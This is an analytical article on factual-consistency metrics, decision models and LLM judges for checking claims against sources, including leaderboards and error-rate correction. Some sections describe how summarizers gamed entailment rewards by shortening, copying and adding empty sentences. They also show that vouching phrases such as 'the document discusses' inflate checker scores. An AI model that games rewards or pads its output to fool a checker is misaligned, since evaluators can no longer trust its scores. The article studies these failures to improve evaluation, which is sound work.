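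| Metric | Factual correction | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | Clear rise | Falls with added negation, otherwise fairly stable |
| MiniCheck | Clear rise | Falls with added negation, and reacts to several other rewrites |
| AlignScore | Clear rise | Rises as much for an added source sentence as for a correction |
| UniEval | Small rise | Falls with added negation, and reacts more to rewrites than to corrections |
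| SummaC | Small rise at most | Rises most for an added source sentence |
| QuestEval | No change | Rises most for an added source sentence |

GPT-4 was best at telling the two kinds of edit apart. MiniCheck and AlignScore noticed corrections but also reacted to harmless changes.

A higher score after adding a source sentence to the summary is weaker evidence against a classifier than it seems, because another supported sentence should raise any score that averages over sentences. In the invented example of the two-sentence summary about the Mill Street bridge, the sentences score 0.95 and 0.10. Adding a copied sentence that scores 0.99 raises the mean from 0.525 to 0.68. That average is correct, but the summary still contains the false date.

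### Raising scores with empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace next tried to raise scores on purpose. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's top-scoring summaries, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote claims that the summary was faithful, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

These phrases, used alone in place of a summary, scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. That was three to eight times the gain from replacing a small summarizer with a large one. Adding one of these phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors.

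In one hand-picked example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date and 0.76 to the same claim followed by a sentence vouching for it. The added sentence scored 0.93 alone. Averaging the two sentences' scores would give 0.63, which accounts for most of the increase. In another hand-picked example, adding "The document discusses" to a claim that water has "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold.

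An empty sentence can also lower the scores, as a remark that complex topics require "a multifaceted approach" did. The vouching phrases hardly changed QuestEval's scores. They lowered GPT-4's, and its output sometimes described the phrase as misleading. But GPT-4's score could rise when a disclaimer that "interpretations may differ" replaced the whole summary.

Few summarizers produce such phrases by accident, so this is mainly a problem when somebody is optimizing for the score. Checking each sentence separately also prevents an empty sentence from raising the score of a false one.

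### Long documents, negation and numbers

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* applied similar rewrites to summaries of much longer sources. These are average scores for summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
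| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, convolutional | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing made no real difference to MiniCheck-7B but cost AlignScore over a quarter of its score.

The study counts the drops in the last column as failures, but many of them may be correct. GPT-4o was told to add negations without changing the meaning, but it often changed it. For example, it turned a statement that neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not. An NLI model found that 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries contradicted the originals, compared with about 5% or less for every other rewrite. The study argues that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences look contradictory, but that doesn't fit the example about neural solvers. If many of the negated summaries are wrong, their scores should fall,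 and the worse result is AlignScore's on science fiction stories, where its average rose from 0.18 to 0.20. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4 a very similar instruction and only spot-checked the results, so their finding about negation is uncertain too.

The amount of source text around the evidence also affects scores. AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries was 0.36 when it compared each summary sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when it included the two sentences on either side of each source sentence. With the same added context, its average for the science fiction summaries was 0.24, although experts wrote them. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore not equally strict for both kinds of text.

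A model that learns to handle one kind of change to a number may not handle another. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) altered true claims to make them false. A model trained only on unaltered claims lost 83% to 90% of its accuracy on the two hardest kinds of alteration. Training on every kind made models robust, but leaving out masked numbers lowered accuracy on claims with masked numbers by 80 percentage points.

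### Equally accurate checkers with different verdicts

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact's validation data, divided into 14 datasets. MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-Turbo had almost the same average balanced accuracy (77.4% and 76.2%), but they often flagged different claims. The paper measured overlap as the number of claims both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. If each flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The measured overlap was below 50% on five of the datasets and below 65% on nine. A team that uses only one checker to study its system's errors may therefore get a skewed view of them.

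The checkers can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones. MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but its rates were roughly reversed.

Word overlap affected all five checkers. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also rejected more supported claims when the wording was very different from the source's. Some of this may be due to wrong labels, which Godbole and Jia assumed were rare. MiniCheck-7B also accepted claims about 6% less often when it received long documents in 500-word chunks, and the new rejections were most common where a claim's words came from different chunks.

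These mistakes distort estimates of how often a system hallucinates. On interview summaries, GPT-4-Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while MiniCheck's RoBERTa model, with the same balanced accuracy, overestimated it by 11.2. These errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when a single unsupported claim made a whole summary count as unfaithful. The mistakes also affect some systems more than others. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4-Turbo overestimated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by only 0.8.

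Godbole and Jia found a fairly cheap remedy. They took labelled outputs from one system, set MiniCheck-7B's threshold so that its error rate matched the human one, and applied it to five other systems. The table shows the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points:

| RAGTruth outputs | No adjustment | Threshold matched to error rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
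| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made the error-rate estimates worse. When unsupported claims are rare, balanced accuracy can rise if the classifier catches a few more of them, even if it also wrongly flags many supported claims. Those false alarms inflate the estimated error rate.

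### When a biased checker still ranks systems correctly

A developer who only wants to know which of two systems hallucinates less doesn't need the exact rates, and Godbole and Jia's results on rankings are less alarming than the rest. GPT-4-Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, but they did so by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or by missing one that the labels did show. No checker significantly reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels. The evidence is limited because no dataset has more than six systems and most pairs were too close to separate.

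A little algebra shows when a biased checker gets the order right. If a checker has acceptance rate $a$ and catch rate $c$, and a share $p$ of a system's claims are unsupported, the share it flags is

$$f = cp + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-a) + (a+c-1)p$$

Suppose the classifier's accuracies on unsupported and supported claims, $a$ and $c$, are the same for every system. If its balanced accuracy is above 50% ($a + c > 1$), systems with a larger share of unsupported claims will have a larger share of claims flagged, given a large enough sample. But the gaps between systems will look smaller than they are, because the true gaps are multiplied by $a + c - 1$.

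Take a checker that accepts 90% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones, so that every gap shrinks by half. In this invented example, system A mostly copies from the source and system B paraphrases:

| | Truly unsupported | Flagged, with equal rates | Flagged, if the checker accepts only 80% of B's supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| System B | 10% | 15% | 24% |

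With equal rates, B correctly comes out ahead, but establishing the difference would take more than four times as many claims as with perfect labels. In the last column, a bias against paraphrase makes the better system look worse.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) simulated choosing a judge to rank models. Choosing by plain accuracy or F1 led to roughly 30% to 50% more ranking error than choosing by balanced accuracy. But each simulated judge had the same true and false positive rates for every model, which may not hold in practice. For this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes a constant bias from one that favors a particular group.

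Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found unequal errors in a related task, the automatic detection of unsupported claims in answers about things that don't exist, such as invented films. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt that produced the answers. The samples were small, and the differences between these rates weren't statistically significant. In a larger comparison of two prompts on the same questions, the difference was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to a separate language model used as the reference. Two other comparisons kept their direction. Crayton recommends checking the scorer on matched outputs from both sides of a comparison, which for faithfulness would mean labelling outputs from both systems on the same sources.

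Wei and Jia (2021) showed in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that a biased but low-variance metric can pick the better of two machine translation systems more reliably than a small number of human judgments can.

It is most plausible that the checker has equal error rates on two systems when they write in a similar style, and least plausible when somebody has trained one of them to score well on the checker.

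### Entailment as a training reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on ANLI to train a summarizer. The summarizer wrote summaries of BBC articles, the T5 scored them, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely. The reward for a summary $y$ was

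$$(1-\alpha)\log P(E) + \alpha\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the current summarizer gives to $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before this training. The second term penalizes summaries that the original summarizer was unlikely to produce, which discourages nonsense that gets a high score from the classifier. A smaller α lets the summarizer move further from the original.

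| | Original | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

Training did improve the summaries, since people judged twice as many supported. But it mostly removed the errors that the classifier could detect, so the classifier's verdict became much less informative. Before training, people found about 73% of the summaries unsupported and the classifier rejected 36%, so it could have caught at most half of the bad ones. After training with α = 0.1, people found 43% unsupported and the classifier rejected only 5%, so it could have caught at most about an eighth.

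Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported. In 28 of them, the problem was a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article didn't mention his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on information from its training instead of the article. This wouldn't be surprising, because many ANLI labels depend on outside knowledge.

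The summarizer also learned to avoid risk by giving less detail. Roit and colleagues studied 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training, nearly always to "entailed". Of these, 27 lost a detail and 13 became vaguer, as when astronauts who had "landed in Florida" instead "returned to Earth". Copying increased only slightly, and raters found the shorter summaries more concise. But a summarizer with 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of the reference summaries, which is a clear case of *reward hacking* (earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted).

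Entailment scores can also guide a model without further training. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) searches through possible answers and scores them much as zero-shot SummaC does, but with a heavy penalty for contradictions. Copied sentences would probably score well under this rule too.

### Copying instead of writing

Copying becomes a bigger problem with long answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that MiniCheck-7B accepted. The results are for Qwen3.5-9B on one question set. An "empty" sentence is one that MiniCheck-7B accepts with only the question as its source, such as "The song was released."

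| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the reward alone, the model wrote almost nothing and copied most of what it did write. Each penalty fixed one problem and made others worse. The share of reference answers contained in the model's answers fell in all three cases, from 45.5% to between 20.2% and 41.8%.

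The checker's higher scores for copied text are justified. In RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences are unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, which is why Maynez and colleagues warned against measuring quality by entailment alone.

Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

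1. Less than half of it consists of runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
2. The checker doesn't accept it on the basis of the question alone.
3. The checker accepts it on the basis of the passages.

They also compared each sentence with all the other sentences in eight sampled answers. The usual method rewards or penalizes each answer as a whole, so it reinforces a copied sentence whenever the rest of the answer scores well.

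To test for gaming, the researchers tracked copying, length, empty sentences and refusals, and used evaluators that had played no part in the training. They tested four models on five question sets. According to Gemma-4-31B, a prompted judge, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%. MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model found 46% more supported sentences per answer among those the models wrote themselves. The MiniCheck result is weaker evidence because this checker and the reward checker were both trained on ANLI examples.

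Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model on one question set, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. Gemma, the automatic judge, measured a proportionally larger drop, from 27.9% to 17.4%, so it may have somewhat overstated the improvement. The share of sentences just under the copying limit fell from 11.3% to 9.2%, so the models didn't learn to copy just below it. In blind comparisons of 75 pairs of whole answers, people preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times.

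The new reward gives no credit for declining to answer, so the trained models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

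## Small checkers, decision models and LLM judges in use

In late 2026, a developer who wants to check claims against a source can use a small trained classifier such as MiniCheck, prompt a large language model as a judge, or use a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each of several preset answers and writes no text. The first commercial decision model came out in September 2026, and by November decision models held the top places on LLM-AggreFact.

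### How a decision model works

TypeSafe AI released the first decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble followed within weeks. Microsoft also offers one for verification, among other uses, according to Smith (2026) in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes an input made up of a "state", which is the text to judge, and one or more typed questions. For a faithfulness check, the state could be the newspaper story about the Mill Street bridge and the claim "The Mill Street bridge opened in 1931". The question would be whether the story supports the claim, with "supported" and "unsupported" as the preset answers.

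TypeSafe keeps Jev's design secret. Most of the open models work roughly as *GLiDE* (2026), which presents one of them, explains:

1. The prompt contains the text, the question and the possible answers, each with a letter.
2. It ends with "Answer: (", so the next token that a language model would write is one of the letters.
3. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as usual, but the program keeps only the logits of the letters.
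4. A softmax over those few logits gives the probabilities.

For example, if the logits were 1.2 for "supported" and 4.4 for "unsupported", the probabilities would be 0.04 and 0.96. The model needs only one pass to produce them, whereas a judge that writes out its answer needs another pass for every token.

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to judge whether text is faithful to its source. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, for example, is a small set of extra weights for Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. Clef puts all the questions about a text into one prompt and adds layers that compare each answer with its question.

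The parts added to a language model to get probabilities out of it seem to matter less than the model itself. Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, rebuilt four published methods, added a simpler one, and trained all five on the same data. With a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, all five were between 81.3% and 82.0% accurate, although the largest added 27 million parameters and the simplest half a million. Moving to a 4-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 4 points on the datasets used in training and by 11 points on others.

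*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that open language models perform comparably to Jev without fine-tuning if the program reads their probabilities in this way. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and found no evidence that the format itself improves accuracy. The clearest gains were in speed and cost. A decision model is therefore similar to an LLM judge that doesn't generate text.

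A decision model is also close to an NLI classifier. Both process the source and the claim together and use a softmax to turn a few logits into probabilities. MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model already works in nearly the same way, using the probability of the token "1" as its score. Tang and Zheng list NLI models that accept new labels at run time among the predecessors of decision models.

An NLI classifier learns its labels in training, whereas the user of a decision model writes the question and the possible answers. A developer can therefore instruct the model to accept common knowledge, or add the answer "not mentioned", without retraining it. The leading decision models are also much larger than most NLI classifiers, and their developers train them for many jobs, such as sorting customer complaints.

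Being free to write the answers is also a weakness, because their wording can change the verdict. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which different names for "yes" and "no" flipped one small open model's decisions about four times as often as another's. The threshold also needs attention because, according to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), Jev's probabilities on yes/no questions rank cases well but are poorly placed relative to 0.5.

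Rastogi and Saravia found that asking about every sentence of a summary in one prompt made checking 1.6 times faster without lowering accuracy, but the answers still depended on the order of the questions. Long sources can also cause problems. Cloudflare's hosting service cuts a long text to roughly its first 2,000 tokens, according to OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. A checker that receives only part of a report will reject claims that the missing part supports.

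Some decision models are small enough to run on a laptop. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models locally, found that the 9-billion-parameter Nimble averaged 91 milliseconds per decision while playing Pac-Man, though decisions about a long document would take longer.

### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026

Hobbs and Hinson list the six published systems with the highest averages as of 15 November 2026, all of them decision models, alongside their own system, GauntletScore. These are balanced accuracies:

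| Checker | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 87.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 89.0 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Undisclosed | 78.7 | 67.2 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | Undisclosed | 78.5 | 63.9 | 89.2 | 60.2 |
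| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 88.9 | 60.1 |

GPT-4 had the best average in the 2024 comparison, 75.3% on the ten datasets the benchmark then had. Progress since then looks modest. MiniCheck-7B, which Bespoke Labs built before Nimble, averages 77.4% on the current eleven datasets, only 0.4 points below the 9-billion-parameter Nimble. On ExpertQA, no checker scored above 60% in 2024, and the best of these systems scores 60.6%. Wrong and ambiguous labels are probably part of the reason the gains are small, so the checkers may have improved more than their scores have.

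GauntletScore combines three models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers and don't identify. Readers A and B are decision models from different companies, and reader C is a general frontier model. The system works like this:

1. Readers A and B judge the claim as a whole, and the system also splits it into parts and puts typed questions about each part to the readers.
2. If A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence, the system accepts it.
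3. Otherwise reader C checks the claim too.
4. A fixed formula starts at even odds and adjusts them for each answer, with a limit on how far one answer can move the result. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it, and a weighted vote settles other disagreements.

GauntletScore's average of 79.51% is 1.7 points above reader A alone and 2.2 points above reader B alone. Much of both leads comes from AggreFact-CNN, where each claim is a whole summary of a news article. Without that dataset, the leads shrink to 0.9 and 1.3 points. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN, while reader A caught 21. It also got 15 summaries right that reader A got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. A single model might achieve much of the same improvement if the summaries were split for it.

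The panel also has no clear advantage over its strongest member. On a sample of 2,992 claims, reader C alone scored 79.6% and GauntletScore 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. GauntletScore doesn't save much money either, because it consulted reader C on about four claims in five. Its main advantage is that it keeps a record of the answers behind each verdict. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They haven't released its code, but they have released its predictions, so others can check the score.

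Agreement between the two cheap models, Readers A and B, seems to identify easy cases. It settled 5,911 claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. About 78% of the claims in the benchmark are supported, so labeling the same number of randomly chosen claims as supported would have been right only about 78% of the time.

The readers also make different kinds of mistakes. In the sample, the decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Reader C accepted 80% and caught 80%.

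### Equal scores, unequal errors

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) shows the same pattern in a direct comparison of Jev with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released a few months before the current GPT-6.2. Both models received the same 495 claims and equivalent instructions. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact's development data, 45 from each dataset.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
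|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, average of the eleven datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Supported claims accepted | 82% | 73% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost of 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

The second row follows from the other counts in the paper. Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev for practically the same balanced accuracy. But Astra accepted only 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 46, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Astra is the stricter judge, so it also rejected more of the supported claims.

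The tie is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favor to 4.5 in Jev's. Jev also scored five points below its leaderboard score of 78.7%, which is just outside the 95% interval for this result (68.5% to 77.9%), so the instructions or the choice of claims may have put it at a disadvantage.

The prompt also told Astra to leave reasoning out of its answer, and at the "low" effort setting in the table, it used no internal reasoning on most claims. Raising the effort setting increased the cost to $10.70 and balanced accuracy only to 74.1%. These results don't fully test a judge that has room to reason.

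Do Rosario and Atef also tried MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model, but excluded it because their version scored suspiciously low and they couldn't find out why. Their study therefore has no usable result for a small trained checker on the same claims. In the 2024 comparison, MiniCheck cost roughly $0.02 per thousand claims and GPT-4 about $8. A frontier judge costs about as much now as it did then, while the best cheap checkers score several points higher than they did.

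Do Rosario founded CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification, and Atef works there. The company is a paying customer of both model providers and has a commercial interest in cheap verification. They disclose this and have released all their predictions and code.

### Passing doubtful claims to a stronger model

Combining two checkers that make different mistakes might work better than using either one alone. A *cascade* gives every claim to the cheap model, keeps its confident verdicts and sends (*escalates*) the remaining claims to the expensive model. If p is Jev's probability that a claim is supported, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. With a threshold of 0.8, a claim scored 0.95 or 0.05 keeps Jev's verdict, and one scored 0.6 goes to Astra.

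Do Rosario and Atef simulated this from the stored verdicts and chose the threshold on different claims from those they scored:

| | Escalated | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost of 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 0% | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random escalation | 30.9% | 73.4% | – | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | 100% | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

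The cascade matched Astra's balanced accuracy for a third of the price, but so did sending a random 30.9% of the claims to Astra. The reason is simple. If a share r of the claims goes to Astra at random, the expected score is a mixture of the two models' scores:

$$(1-r)\times 73.27 + r\times 73.83$$

With r = 0.309, this is 73.4%. The two models score almost the same, so any mixture of them does too, and the saving comes from using Astra less often.

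To do better than random, the cascade has to escalate the claims that Jev gets wrong and Astra gets right. There are only 34 of these, because Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims and Astra was also wrong on 66 of those. Escalating another 41 claims would replace a right answer from Jev with a wrong one from Astra.

Jev's confidence is also only a moderate guide to its mistakes. Its probabilities separate supported from unsupported claims with an AUC of 0.868, but its confidence separates its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.722. If the system could escalate exactly the claims Jev gets wrong, balanced accuracy would be 82.9%.

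Using confidence to choose which claims to escalate may still help somewhat. It beat random escalation by 0.7 to 2.5 points at all six budgets that Do Rosario and Atef tried, but 495 claims are too few to show that the advantage is real. In this test, they also set the thresholds on the same claims they scored, which inflated the cascade's best score to 75.8%, 1.7 points above the result with held-out claims.

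Compared with Jev alone, the cascade costs 61 times as much and gains 0.8 points, which could easily be noise. It also let through fewer unsupported claims, which is a better reason to use it, although the evidence for this difference is borderline. Developers who want fewer misses can also raise Jev's threshold for accepting a claim, and the only drawback is more false alarms. They can't do this with Astra because OpenAI doesn't provide its token probabilities.

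### When errors are rare

Whether a strict or a lenient checker is better depends partly on how common errors are. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, and that a decision model checks them with the rates in Hobbs and Hinson's sample, accepting 89% of supported claims and catching 67% of unsupported ones:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 801 | 99 | 900 |
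| Unsupported claims | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Total | 834 | 166 | 1,000 |

Only 67 of the 166 flags (40%) are correct, so a reviewer who reads every flag will spend most of the time on supported claims. Of the 834 accepted claims, 33 are unsupported, so removing every flagged claim lowers the error rate from 10% to 4%.

The other systems in the sample would have given these results on the same 1,000 claims:

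| Checker | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 89% | 67% | 166 | 40% | 33 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 235 | 33% | 22 |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 262 | 30% | 20 |

The frontier model and the decision model have balanced accuracies within two points of each other, but the frontier model raises almost 100 more flags and finds 13 more errors. The extra flags could be worth checking in a summary of a drug trial but not in an internal search tool. If only 2% of claims were unsupported, 89% of the decision model's flags would be false alarms.

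The share of flagged claims is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Here it is 16.6%, and the true rate is 10%. A developer who knows the checker's acceptance rate a and catch rate c can recover the true share p by rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share f:

$$p = \frac{f-(1-a)}{a+c-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.166 − 0.11)/(0.89 + 0.67 − 1), or 0.056/0.56, which is 10%.

Small mistakes in the rates change the result a lot. If the developer believes the acceptance rate is 91% instead of 89%, the formula gives 13%, and if they believe it is 87%, it gives 7%.

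The correction can fail badly when someone applies the same rates to different generators. In this invented example, 10% of each generator's claims are unsupported and the checker catches 67% of them, but it accepts plain copying more readily than paraphrase:

| Generator | Supported claims accepted | Claims flagged | Corrected with the average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly copies | 95% | 11.2% | 0.4% |
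| Paraphrases | 83% | 22.0% | 19.6% |

The average acceptance rate is still 89%, but the corrected figures make one generator look almost perfect and the other twice as bad as it is. The correction divides by 0.56, which widens the false gap between them.

Rates vary this much between kinds of text. Reader A accepted 97% of supported claims on AggreFact-CNN and 70% on ExpertQA. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-Turbo overestimated the errors of small models much more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that rates also vary between generators.

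A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the flagged claims and a random sample of the accepted ones for each generator. In the 1,000 claims above, they would find that about 40% of the flagged claims and 4% of the accepted ones were unsupported. The estimate is then 0.166 × 0.40 + 0.834 × 0.04, which is again 10%. This method doesn't assume that the checker performs the same on every generator, but it requires human labels for each generator.

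### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

These problems apply to Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often a trained checker flags their summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) used the first version of HHEM as its checker, and its table of 1 November 2023 listed hallucination rates of 3.0% for GPT-4 and 5.6% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Vectara announced HHEM-2.0 in April 2024 and later moved the leaderboard to version 2.1, as described in its *HHEM 2.1*.

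The articles were mostly short, with a median length of about 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues. Over time, the top models' scores grew closer. Nearly two years after the launch, Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex, including part of a reference manual for a chip.

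Each language model summarizes every article, with instructions to use only the article's text and infer nothing. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hard ones. Vectara therefore also publishes how often each model answers. The current checker is a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, according to dev.co, and the articles are not public. Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations.

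When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Hobbs and Hinson report that in the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures can't show that hallucination has increased since 2023, because both the articles and the checker have changed. Comparing models in the same table is more reasonable, but it still depends on how HHEM treats each model's style.

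If HHEM is equally prone to false alarms on every model's output, false alarms can't explain much of the difference between the models' rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's total rate was 3.3%, so false alarms would add at most about three points to any model's rate. Most of Gemini 4 Argon's 12.1% would then be real errors, and the true rates would probably be higher still, since no checker catches every error.

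But newer models may paraphrase more or draw more conclusions from the text, and HHEM may wrongly reject some of those summaries. Some flags may also be correct only by a strict standard. In VeriGray, for example, GPT-5 wrote more sentences that were doubtful, mostly because they depended on outside knowledge, than sentences that were clearly unfaithful. The leaderboard's instructions forbid such additions, so it is fair to count them as errors, but many readers wouldn't call them hallucinations.

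The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations. On *FaithBench*, HHEM-2.1-Open accepted 97% of faithful summaries and caught 8% of unfaithful ones. The leaderboard's current checker can't have those rates, because no model could then score above 8%. But an earlier HHEM-based ranking put about a third of the model pairs in *FaithBench* in the wrong order. Anyone choosing between two models a few points apart would learn more by running both on their own documents and labelling a sample of the summaries.
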